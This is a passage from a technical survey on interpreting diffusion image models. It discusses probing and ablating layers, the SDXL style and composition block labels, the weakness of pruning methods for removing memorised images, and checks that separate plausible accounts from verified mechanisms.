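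At the first step, before the model had removed any noise, the middle block gave an average IoU of about 0.26. The network's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point, so the activations seem to reveal a layout that isn't yet visible in the estimate. This answers one objection to the early depth results. However, the 0.26 needs a baseline. Marking the whole picture as "church" gives an IoU equal to the share of the picture that the church covers, so this method would score 0.25 for objects that cover a quarter of the picture.

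Predictions improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off. If the model always used the information that can be read from it, editing the layout should have worked best in the second half. Tinaz and colleagues tested this by adding an object's features to the middle block's update in one quarter of the picture and subtracting them elsewhere. In other runs, they added features for a style, such as cartoon, across the whole picture.

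| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Strength of the layout edit | Style edit counted as successful | LPIPS after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4,000 | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 400 | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 1,000 | 78% | 0.114 |

By chance, an object would be in the chosen quarter 25% of the time. Against that baseline, layout edits worked early and failed completely at the end, when the layout was easy to read. This is probably because the latent already shows where everything is. The middle block has a copy of this information, and changing the copy does little because skip connections carry the original around the block.

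The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the early layout edit was ten times as strong as the middle one and the final stage covers half as much of the noise schedule as each of the others. Trying the same range of strengths at every stage would separate the effect of timing from that of strength.

The success rates for style look high partly because any increase in CLIP similarity to the target style counts as a success, so random changes would succeed about half the time. The average increase was 0.021 in the middle stage, but only 0.007 in the early stage and 0.006 in the final one. Early edits also changed the composition drastically, as measured by LPIPS, and final edits changed little except texture. Style was therefore easiest to edit in the middle stage. These results show when one block can influence style, but they don't establish whether the model normally produces style in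 that block.

### Turning the text encoder's layers into pictures

Another way to read a layer is to let the image model draw what the layer contains. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, did this for the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. They took the vectors $h^{\ell}$ for the prompt from layer $\ell$, skipped the remaining layers, and generated a picture from the result:

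$$I_\ell = \text{Diff}\big(\text{LN}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

LN is the encoder's final normalisation, which rescales the vectors, and Diff is the whole image-generation process.

In DeepFloyd, whose encoder has about 25 layers, single objects usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, and objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20. Prompts with two coloured objects produced correct pictures only around layers 20 to 24. Pictures from earlier layers often contained the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared by layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only at the top layers.

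Toker and colleagues interpret this as the encoder gradually building up a representation of the scene. But the image model was trained only on output from the encoder's last layer. If the picture from layer 8 shows a pink truck instead of a pink horse, the encoder may not have connected "pink" with "horse" yet, or it may have connected them in a form that the image model can't use. The second explanation is plausible because the paper's appendix shows that the pictures become meaningless when the final normalisation is left out, even though the vectors come from the same layer.

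A correct picture is therefore better evidence than a wrong one. If the image model draws a pink horse from layer 8's output, that output must contain the horse's colour in a form the model can use, unless the model was lucky. To interpret a wrong picture, a researcher could train a linear probe on layer 8 to tell "pink horse, yellow truck" from "yellow horse, pink truck", and test it on new objects and colours. If the probe succeeds where the picture fails, the problem lies in how the image model uses the layer's output.

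The paper also reports that about 80% of the simple prompts that failed at the last layer had produced a correct picture from at least one earlier layer. Later layers may spoil a good representation, or some of the earlier successes may have been lucky guesses. DeepFloyd had six earlier layers in the test. If each had an independent 30% chance of producing a correct picture, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.7^6$, or 88%. Generating more pictures from the successful layer with new seeds would show whether it was reliably better.

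*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the problem by working with the encoder's final output. It finds that one or two tokens usually hold most of the meaning of a word or phrase. In FLUX, removing the other tokens reduced errors in the pictures by 21%, so those tokens were apparently doing more harm than good, even if a probe could have read information from them.

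### Testing whether a block uses or produces the information

Removing only what the probe reads connects a probing result to a particular block. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}(h-\bar h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Afterwards the probe gives the same answer for every picture, while all directions at right angles to $w$ stay as they were. The edit uses the average instead of zero for the same reason as mean replacement does.

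Where the researcher makes this edit determines what it tests. Suppose a probe can read the subject's position from the tokens that enter block 30. To test whether block 30 uses this information, the researcher edits only the copy that goes into its attention and feed-forward layers, and lets the residual connection carry the original past them:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + g\,f(x'_{\text{in}})$$

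Later blocks still receive the position from $x_{\text{in}}$. If the subject moves or loses its shape, block 30 was using the information. If nothing changes, another block may have compensated, or block 30 may only have been passing the information on.

Testing whether block 30 contributes the information requires a different edit. The researcher trains a probe on the block's update $u$, not on the running total, and removes what that probe reads:

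$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + u'$$

If the picture changes, this part of the update matters. The block could still be repeating something it received, so the researcher should also probe its input. If the probe can read a property from the update but not from the input, that property is a good candidate for something the block computes.

Both edits need a control that removes an equally large part of the activation in a random direction. The researcher should also train a new probe after the edit, because the same information may be present in other directions. If the new probe still works, an unchanged picture is only weak evidence that the block doesn't need the information.

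Removing the information tests whether it is necessary. To test what it controls, the researcher can set it to a chosen value and predict the result, as in the experiments that moved an object. If the value is copied from another run, the experiment also needs a control like the one in Quirke's arithmetic experiment. Here, the control is a run with the same value but a different scene.

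## Two claims followed through several methods: the SDXL style block and memorised images

Researchers have tested a few claims about layers with several methods, so we can check whether the methods agree. One claim is that SDXL's down.2.1 is the "composition" block and up.0.1 is the "style" block, as many users and papers call them. Another is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores memorised training images in a small set of weights. The style label has held up fairly well, but the claim about memorised images has not.

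### Where the labels came from

The prompt enters SDXL's U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. Six of them contain ten cross-attention layers each and the other five contain two each, so they are larger units than the blocks of FLUX. Their names give their position, counting from 0. For example, down.2.1 is the second block in the third group of the half that shrinks the latent, and up.0.1 is the second block in the first group of the half that enlarges it.

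*InstantStyle* (Wang, Spinelli and colleagues, 2024) is a method for copying the style of a reference picture without copying its objects. It uses IP-Adapter, an add-on that encodes the reference as CLIP vectors and feeds them to the cross-attention layers through separate keys and values. When the adapter's strength was high, objects from the reference tended to appear in the new picture. Wang and colleagues examined the blocks separately and found that up.0.1 carried the reference's colours, materials and atmosphere, while down.2.1 carried its structure and composition. For most pictures, feeding the reference to up.0.1 alone was enough to copy the style.

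This supports a claim of sufficiency, but the evidence for the two labels is a figure with example pictures. The strength of the reference's influence also matters. Wang and colleagues note that lowering the adapter strength already prevents most of the leaks, and feeding the reference to one block instead of 11 also weakens its total influence. A fair test of up.0.1 would compare it with the other ten-layer blocks at the same strength, because a two-layer block has only a fifth as many layers to pass on the reference.

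Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues, in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, arrived at the same style block by fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction $\Delta W$:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. B-LoRA learns corrections for two blocks from a single picture, then uses one for the picture's content and the other for its style. To choose the blocks, Frenkel and colleagues divided the U-Net into eight parts: the six ten-layer blocks, and the smaller blocks at each end. They trained each part alone and each pair together, and compared how well the results redrew the picture. The best pair was up.0.0 for content and up.0.1 for style.

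Comparing the 15 pairs of ten-layer blocks is useful because each pair has the same number of layers. But Frenkel and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and a pair can redraw a picture well without separating its style from its content. The pair of down.2.1 and up.0.1 also redrew the picture satisfactorily, but the researchers preferred up.0.0 to down.2.1 because they thought up.0.1 would otherwise have to learn details of the content as well.

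The two studies therefore agree on the style block but pair it with different blocks. *InstantStyle* identifies down.2.1 as the layout block, while B-LoRA identifies up.0.0 as the content block. These findings don't contradict each other, because layout and content are different, but B-LoRA offers little support for calling down.2.1 the composition block.

*UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls B-LoRA's split between content and style coarse-grained, because B-LoRA can't recover what the subject would look like without the picture's style. The published version, *UnZipLoRA* (2025), adds in its supplement that one block can't capture all the information in a picture with fine details, and it uses more blocks for both content and style. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) changes the training instead. It learns the content correction first, freezes it, and then learns the style correction, so that the second contains only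 style. If this change in training improves the separation, then the separation doesn't depend only on the choice of blocks.

### Removing blocks from SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the blocks of SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in a single step. With one step, each block runs only once, so its effects at different noise levels can't get mixed up.

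They first removed the update of each of the 11 blocks in turn and looked at the images generated from five prompts. Removing the update had a relatively large effect for four of the blocks.

| Block removed | What changed |
|---|---|
| down.2.1 | The whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects and the framing |
| mid.0 | Subtle changes that were hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | Local details, with the composition mostly intact |
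| up.0.1 | Most colours and textures |

All four are ten-layer blocks. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance only 4.5% of the time (15 of the 330 ways to choose four blocks from 11), so size probably explains part of the ranking. It can't explain all of it, because the other two ten-layer blocks, down.2.0 and up.0.2, had less effect.

### Switching features on and off

Surkov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the updates of these four blocks, using 1.5 million prompts, so the features describe what each block adds. Each dictionary had 5,120 features. To test a feature, the researchers added its direction to the block's update in chosen parts of the picture:

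$$u'_{ij} = u_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the update at position $(i,j)$, $f$ is the feature's direction and $A_{ij}$ is the strength at that position.

One of their case studies used a prompt for a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. The most active features in up.0.1 concerned light, shadow, fur texture and the glow of lamps. When the researchers switched on such features across a picture generated from an empty prompt, the images looked like textures. This fits the style label well, as long as "style" includes lighting and material.

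The features in down.2.1 fit the label "composition" less well, because they determine which things are in the scene, while the label suggests only how those things are arranged. Several corresponded to phrases in the prompt, such as the sloth, the tuxedo and the party. Switching them off removed strings of lights, umbrellas or people in the background.

The same features also worked in the original SDXL, but the result depended heavily on classifier-free guidance. Adding a "tiger texture" feature in both the prompted and the unprompted pass had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked in the prompted pass alone. Guidance multiplies a change in the prompted pass alone by the guidance scale $s$, but doesn't amplify an equal change in both passes. Surkov and colleagues preferred to add the feature in the prompted pass and subtract it in the unprompted one, which multiplies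 the change by $2s-1$, or 14 at a scale of 7.5. Comparisons of feature strengths between SDXL and SDXL Turbo, which normally runs without guidance, need to allow for this difference.

### Comparing blocks by type of edit

Surkov and colleagues built the benchmark RIEBench to measure the roles of the blocks. It covers nine types of edit, with 296 usable examples out of 450. The procedure for the edit from "bunny" to "pig" is as follows.

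1. Generate both pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ only in the animal.
2. Outline the animal in each picture with a segmentation model.
3. Rank the features of all four blocks by how much more active they are in the pig than in the bunny.
4. Add the top features to the bunny's run and subtract those at the bottom of the ranking.

The score for ranking feature $\rho$ is the difference between its shares of the total activity:

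$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the feature's average activity inside the outline. The researchers then counted how often the top features came from each block. Most came from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for changes of object, content or pose and for adding or deleting objects. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1.

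This is limited evidence for the up.0.1 label because the count records only which features differed in activity. A feature can rank high without influencing the finished picture. Transferring features from one block at a time, with the same number from each, would show how much each block contributes to each type of edit.

The benchmark doesn't support the label for down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues call this surprising, because the block had strong effects when they edited pictures by hand. The benchmark's design may explain the result. The paired pictures start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so their compositions may differ too little for composition features to rank high. Also, none of the nine types of edit requires a new layout. The closest is a change of pose, for which up.0.0 was the most important block.

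### Where layers 15 and 45 fall

Prompt swapping is another test, because it didn't start from the block names and used CLIP to measure how well images matched the prompt. Among SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, Basu and colleagues traced style to three layers starting at 45 and objects to five layers starting at 15. To compare this with the labels, we have to convert the layer numbers into blocks, and the result depends on where the count places the middle block.

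| Block | Layers in forward order | Layers if the middle block comes last |
|---|---|---|
| down.1.0 and down.1.1 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| down.2.0 | 4–13 | 4–13 |
| down.2.1 | 14–23 | 14–23 |
| mid.0 | 24–33 | 60–69 |
| up.0.0 | 34–43 | 24–33 |
| up.0.1 | 44–53 | 34–43 |
| up.0.2 | 54–63 | 44–53 |
| up.1.0 to up.1.2 | 64–69 | 54–59 |

If the layers are numbered in forward order, the style layers (45–47) are in up.0.1 and the object layers (15–19) are in down.2.1. This would agree with the usual labels if we count objects as part of composition. If the middle block is numbered last, the object layers are still in down.2.1, but the style layers are in up.0.2. Starting the count at 1 instead of 0 doesn't change either result.

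Papers use both orders. *InstantStyle* calls down.2.1 the fourth block and up.0.1 the sixth. Counting from 1 in forward order, up.0.1 would be the seventh, so these numbers work only if the middle block comes last or isn't counted. However, the appendix by Basu and colleagues lists the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, OpenJourney and DeepFloyd with the middle block between the down and up blocks. They probably used the same order for SDXL, which would put the style layers in up.0.1.

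Those lists number the key and value matrices separately, giving 32 entries for 16 layers. If the SDXL results were counted the same way, entry 45 would belong to down.2.1 and entry 15 to down.2.0, which would contradict the style label. Separate counting seems unlikely, because the paper describes windows of whole layers out of 70, and both windows would start with a value matrix whose key was outside the window. Still, the mapping to up.0.1 is only likely, and anyone relying on it can check it against the order in the code that produced the SDXL numbers.

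### How independent is the evidence?

The four studies that seem to support the style label aren't all independent. Wang and colleagues name B-LoRA among the works that inspired *InstantStyle*, so they had reason to expect a style block. Surkov and colleagues write that the labels were already known in the community, and cite a video by Matteo Spinelli, a co-author of *InstantStyle*. The community's label and the one in *InstantStyle* may have the same origin. Surkov and colleagues also judged their ablations by eye after learning the labels, which makes it easier to notice a change in colour when up.0.1 is missing.

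All the studies also used closely related weights. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, so its blocks could have kept the same roles, just as OpenJourney could have inherited its locations from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Basu and colleagues provide the most independent evidence, if the forward order is right. A randomly placed window of three layers would lie entirely inside up.0.1 in 8 of 68 positions (12%), and a window of five would lie entirely inside down.2.1 in 6 of 66 (9%). If the placements were independent, both would happen by chance about 1% of the time. That is fairly good evidence, but getting the expected answer is not a reason to choose the forward order.

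The style block may also control more than style. In the same study, the layers that controlled facts, such as who appears as the president of the United States, also started at 45. In forward order, all five are in up.0.1. B-LoRA's style correction often picked up an object's own colour and sometimes things in the background, and in RIEBench up.0.1 was the most important block for background changes. "Appearance" describes most of this better than "style", although it doesn't obviously cover the identity of a president.

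There is reasonable evidence that up.0.1 strongly influences colour, texture and material in SDXL. The evidence that down.2.1 is a composition block is weaker, because it consists mainly of example pictures and the block also affects which objects appear. A direct test would swap the prompt in each of the six ten-layer blocks in turn, and have people who don't know which block was changed rate style, layout, objects and identity. The results would support the style and composition labels if they showed a double dissociation, with up.0.1 having the largest effect on style and down.2.1 the largest on layout.

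The labels don't apply to FLUX, which has no shrinking and enlarging halves. Surkov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 18 of FLUX.1-schnell because its activations were larger than those of other layers, and removing, replacing or steering them had strong effects. But to change a picture, they added a feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. Their FLUX examples therefore show that the feature's direction is meaningful within the network, but not that layer 18 alone controls what it represents. *SplitFlux* (2025) separates content and style in FLUX by fine-tuning, and compares the results with B-LoRA and *UnZipLoRA* using 40 images from earlier projects. Its scores measure how well the finished pictures match their references, so they can show that the method works but not that fine-tuning other blocks would have failed.

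### Removing memorised pictures by cutting a few weights

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost pixel for pixel when given their original captions. This can violate privacy or copyright, so in 2024 two groups looked for the weights responsible.

Hintersdorf and colleagues developed NeMo, which examines the cross-attention layers that turn text vectors into values. It finds neurons that respond unusually strongly to the caption of a memorised picture, tests how each affects the reproduction, and removes those that contribute to it. Chavhan and colleagues adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models. Their version scores each weight in part of the feed-forward layers by multiplying it by the strength of the activations it receives, compares the scores with those for an empty prompt, and removes the top 1%.

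Both methods largely stopped the copying without reducing the general quality of the pictures. This suggested that the memorised pictures had been stored in the removed weights. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this conclusion. Hintersdorf had led the work on NeMo, so he was re-examining his own method.

### The pictures come back

The denoising network normally receives vectors that the text encoder computes from a caption, but it also accepts vectors that don't correspond to any caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for such vectors, called adversarial embeddings, that would make the pruned model produce the memorised picture again.

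They measured copying with SSCD, an image encoder designed to detect copies. They counted a new picture as a reproduction if its similarity to the training picture was above 0.7, and they counted a training picture as still memorised if at least one of ten seeds reproduced it.

| Model and input | Average similarity | Share of images reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original captions | 0.90 | 0.98 |
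| After NeMo, original captions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| After NeMo, other embeddings | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| After Wanda, original captions | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| After Wanda, other embeddings | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Non-memorised pictures, original captions | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Non-memorised pictures, other embeddings | 0.48 | 0.00 |

As the last row shows, the same amount of searching reproduced none of the training pictures that the model had not memorised. Reproducing one of those reliably took more than ten times as much searching. This answers the objection that a long enough search might produce any picture, with the information coming from the embedding and not from the model's weights.

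The search added some information, since it raised the similarity for non-memorised pictures from 0.17 to 0.48. This matters little for NeMo, where the similarity returned to its original level, but more for Wanda, where the average of 0.76 was only just above the threshold and 28% of the pictures did not return. NeMo seems to have removed little besides the response to the caption, while Wanda may also have damaged some of the memories.

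In Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo reduced the share from 1.00 to 0.06, but other embeddings brought it back to 1.00. Wanda reduced it to 0.00, but other embeddings brought it back to 0.53. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not test newer models, because developers now remove more duplicates from the training data and no comparable list of memorised pictures exists for other models. We therefore can't infer from this result whether FLUX or Qwen-Image stores memorised pictures in the same way.

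### Spread through the network, or somewhere else?

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local, meaning that no small set of weights stores a memorised image. They give three more kinds of evidence.

For a single picture, 100 searches from random starting points each found an embedding that reproduced it. These embeddings were further apart than the starting points. This is strong evidence that many different inputs can trigger one memorised image, but it doesn't show where the model stores it, because many inputs could lead to the same small set of weights.

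Next, they compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produced in the first denoising step, always starting from the same noise. The average distance between the activations was about as large as for 100 captions of different memorised pictures, though slightly smaller in the layers that Wanda prunes. Pruning methods choose weights based on activations, so they are likely to choose different weights for different embeddings.

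In the layers that NeMo examines, however, this result is partly automatic. A value is a linear function of a text vector $y$, so for two embeddings

$$v_a - v_b = W_V\,(y_a - y_b)$$

Embeddings that are far apart will usually have values that are far apart, wherever the picture is stored. The comparison also adds up differences over all features, so one hundred activations could share a single feature that triggers the memory and still be far apart on average because they differ in everything else. Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar results in the other parts of the U-Net, which don't receive the text vectors directly, so the first problem can't explain everything, but the second applies there too.

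They also ran the two pruning methods on each embedding and used intersection over union to measure agreement between the selected sets of weights. For Wanda, agreement between embeddings of the same picture was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, but this is misleading because NeMo selected no weights in three of the seven layers, and two empty sets count as perfect agreement.

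An agreement just below 0.6 is far above the 0.005 or so that two random selections of 1% of the weights would have. It matters more that the agreement was about the same for embeddings of one picture as for captions of different pictures. A method that located individual pictures should select more similar weights for the same picture than for different ones. Wanda and NeMo seem instead to select some weights that respond to many memorised captions and others that vary with the input.

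A memorised image could still be stored in a small part of the network that neither method examined. NeMo covers only the value layers in the middle block and in the half that shrinks the latent. If the image were stored in convolutional layers, for example, cutting connections from the text could block the caption without removing the stored image.

Attempts to remove more weights provide some evidence that memorised images aren't stored in a small set of weights. Repeating NeMo with newly found embeddings, and cutting more weights each time, still didn't make the model resistant to such embeddings. Cutting 10% of the weights with Wanda removed the memorised images but badly damaged the model's other images. Fine-tuning all the weights cut the share of memorised images reproduced under adversarial embeddings to 0.02 without reducing general image quality, whereas fine-tuning with LoRA failed.

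Fine-tuning everything shows that changing the whole network is enough, but not that it is necessary. Full fine-tuning also differs from pruning in more than the number of weights changed, because it used many adversarial embeddings for each picture, while the pruning methods normally use one caption. Two older fine-tuning methods for removing concepts relied on a single prompt or variations of it, and 97% to 98% of the memorised pictures returned, so restricting the edit to a few weights can't be the only reason for failure. Fine-tuning single blocks of equal size with the same set of embeddings would better test whether the location matters.

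### What a successful edit shows

Removing the weights that NeMo and Wanda found stopped the model from reproducing most or all of the pictures from their captions. These weights were therefore necessary for that response, but this doesn't show that the pictures were stored in them.

Suppose weights B store a memorised picture, and a caption triggers it through weights A. Another embedding can trigger it through weights C. Disabling A stops the caption from producing the picture, but so does destroying B, and a test that uses only captions can't distinguish the two. An edit to A therefore shows that A can control whether the picture appears, not that A stores it.

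The same problem affects edits that remove a style. Basu and colleagues looked in the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that prompt swapping had identified, and found neurons that responded differently when the prompt named an artist. Switching off 50 to 100 of 1,280 neurons weakened the artist's style in the pictures. They take this as a sign that knowledge of a style can be localised to a few neurons. But the method resembles NeMo's, and the neurons could simply be part of the route from the artist's name to the picture. Searching for other embeddings that restore the style would test this. In their earlier study, the prompt "Starry Night painting" was enough to bring back Van Gogh's style after an edit to the text encoder.

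*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reports a related problem in language models. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to estimate where a model stored a fact, then edited the fact in different layers. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact. If a fact can be changed in many layers, a successful edit in one of them is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

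### Editing other blocks of equal size

An edit, like a prompt swap, needs to be compared with an equally large change elsewhere. Basu and colleagues report that editing the chosen layers worked better than editing all cross-attention layers, but that compares a small edit with a much larger one.

Editing the same number of layers is not enough to make two edits equally large, because some blocks have more weights than others and the same change to the weights can disturb the picture more in one block than in another. A researcher can adjust the strength of each edit until pictures from unrelated prompts change by the same amount, measured by LPIPS for example, and then compare the effects on style.

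| Edit in the chosen block | Equal edits in other blocks | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the style | Leave it mostly intact | The chosen block has special control over the style, for the prompts tested |
| Removes the style | Remove it about as well | The edit works, but gives no reason to single out this block |
| Removes the style only for the original wording | Any result | The edit blocked one route to the style |

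The comparison matters even when the edit improves the pictures. Tokhchukov and colleagues could raise FLUX's preference score by rescaling any one of its 57 blocks, so an improvement after editing a particular block provides very little evidence about that block.

Even the first row of the table supports only a claim about control. To argue that a picture or style is stored in the block, a researcher would also have to show that, after the edit, no other prompt or embedding brings it back and similar pictures and styles remain intact. NeMo and Wanda passed the test with the original captions but failed this second test.

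## What separates a plausible account from a verified mechanism

Kowalczuk and colleagues tried inputs other than captions and cast doubt on the claim that a few weights store memorised pictures, which had looked sound until then. Verifying an account mostly means finding tests like this one, which can rule out rival accounts that fit the earlier results equally well, and even a very small network can have a great many of those.

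### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "at least one input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To explain the network, we have to identify which steps it takes and which neurons carry them out.

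The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was possible to test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. When run on their own, 85 circuits reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. Each had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

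Researchers wrote down two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps, even after swapping in values from other inputs. Both ways fit perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. The evidence could not single out one answer, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability.

Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. FLUX is much larger than these networks but also has much more to do, so we can't extrapolate from them to FLUX. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same steps in different neurons. "Block 30 passes on the style" is a coarser claim that could be true under many of the detailed explanations.

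*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a simpler example, which I have adapted to pictures. Suppose blocks A and B each copy the signal "watercolour" from the prompt, and the picture is a watercolour if at least one of them does. An account could credit the style to A, to B, or to both. Removing everything an account leaves out doesn't distinguish the three, because the style survives in each case. Preferring the simplest account still leaves A and B tied.

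Copying a layer's signal into another run can separate accounts that fit the same ablations. If the researcher copies layer A's "watercolour" signal into a run that asks for a photograph, the picture becomes a watercolour, so B can't be the only layer that produces the style. Doing the same with layer B shows that A isn't the only one either. Prompt swapping is a test of this kind.

### Donkey Kong transistors

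An account can also pass a test of specificity and still describe the wrong function, as Jonas and Kording showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the answers.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a lesion study that removed each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some removals stopped all three games, some stopped none, and others stopped only one. Each transistor does a tiny part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and a removal stopped only one game when that game happened to need that part and the others didn't.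 From the lesion results alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that there are "Donkey Kong transistors".

If removing some of a chip's transistors stops only Donkey Kong and removing others stops only Space Invaders, this double dissociation shows that the games depend on different parts of the chip, but not that any part is dedicated to one game. Similarly, a block whose removal spoils only watercolours might be specific to watercolour, or it might produce soft edges that the other styles in the test didn't need. Generating a photograph of fog with the block removed would help distinguish these explanations, because fog needs soft edges but no watercolour.

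The analogy has limits. People designed the chip around general operations, while training could in principle produce a block that serves one style.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found that activity in parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain none, such as a network with random weights.

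The remedy it proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ the score for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper tried this on BERT, a language model, using 100 randomised copies. Linear probes used each layer's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the randomised copies.

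The other layers may still contain the information, because layers with random weights pass on much of their input, as in the untrained networks used as baselines for image models.

In an image model, repeating the analysis with random weights is a suitable check for methods that read activations, such as probes, attention maps and sparse autoencoders. It doesn't suit ablation, because FLUX with random weights would produce only noise, so ablating a layer couldn't remove a watercolour style. A milder version randomises one block and leaves the others trained. If a probe reads the subject's position just as well from the output of a randomised block 30, the information doesn't come from block 30.

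### Seven checks

Each of the following checks excludes a different rival explanation.

| Check | Rival explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Predict the result for new prompts before running them | The account fits only the prompts that suggested it |
| Intervene on random components of equal size | Any intervention of this size has the same effect |
| Use a second kind of ablation | The damage comes from unfamiliar input, not from lost information |
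| Apply the method to randomised weights | The method finds such patterns in any network of this design |
| Apply the method to a model with a planted mechanism | The method points to the wrong place even when there is a right answer |
| Causal scrubbing | The effect depends on information that the account leaves out |
| Replicate in another model | The result is an accident of one training run |

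A prediction is useful for testing an account only if a rival account predicts something else. "Block 30 makes watercolours" and "block 30 makes soft edges" both predict that watercolours will get worse without the block, so testing another hundred watercolour prompts wouldn't show which account is right.

Wu and Summa ablated sinks in two ways. In one, they stopped other tokens from attending to a sink. In the other, they left the attention unchanged and replaced the values that the sink passes on, for instance with zeros or an average. They report consistent conclusions from both. Because the two methods disturb the network differently, a side effect of one is less likely to explain the result.

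Researchers can test a method for finding mechanisms by planting a known one in a model, although this doesn't verify any particular account of how the model works. For language models, Google DeepMind's Tracr (2023) converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the mechanism in advance. For FLUX, one researcher could train a small change to a single block that turns pictures blue whenever the prompt contains an invented word, then have a colleague try to find the block. Planting the same change in two blocks would show whether the method still works when one block can make up for the loss of the other. A method that fails these tests shouldn't be trusted on mechanisms the model learned in its ordinary training, but one that passes may still fail on them because they are probably less tidy.

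Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether an account is complete. The account has to state what information each component passes on. The researcher then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the account is right.

1. If a component supposedly passes on only the style, its activations come from another prompt with the same style and a different subject.
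2. If the account leaves a component out, its activations come from an arbitrary prompt.
3. The researcher makes all the replacements at once and checks whether the picture still has the requested style.

If the style disappears after the replacements an account permits, the account is wrong or incomplete. Passing this test is weak evidence if the account is vague. For example, an account in which every component transmits everything it receives permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

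### When full verification is unaffordable

A reasonable objection is that nobody can do all this for a large model. FLUX has 57 blocks, so there are $2^{57}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, sets of blocks that could be removed. At the rate assumed earlier for pairs of blocks, testing them all would take one H100 processor nearly four trillion years. There would be far more sets to test if they were made up of individual neurons, as in the XOR study.

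A claim about one block doesn't require testing every set of blocks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of randomised network need no more than one extra pass, and that a bootstrap can reuse stored activations. Random-block controls take more compute because they need new pictures, but 20 random sets with 64 pictures each would take under five hours.

When the evidence doesn't support a broad claim, the researcher can narrow it. Wu and Summa limit theirs to the scores they used, to standard attention and to what happens during generation, and leave open whether sinks are useful in training. A narrow claim can be well verified even if the mechanism behind it is unknown.

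Narrowing a claim is different from running fewer tests, which can only add to the accounts that fit perfectly. In the example with blocks A and B, a researcher who never forces a signal on has three accounts that fit. The researcher can then conclude only that at least one of A and B supplies the style. This claims less than "A supplies the style" and is true under all three accounts.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to change the style of a picture may only need an account that predicts what an edit will do. That standard is reasonable for editing, but anyone who claims the model works in a particular way still has to rule out the alternatives.

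### A circuit for spatial relations

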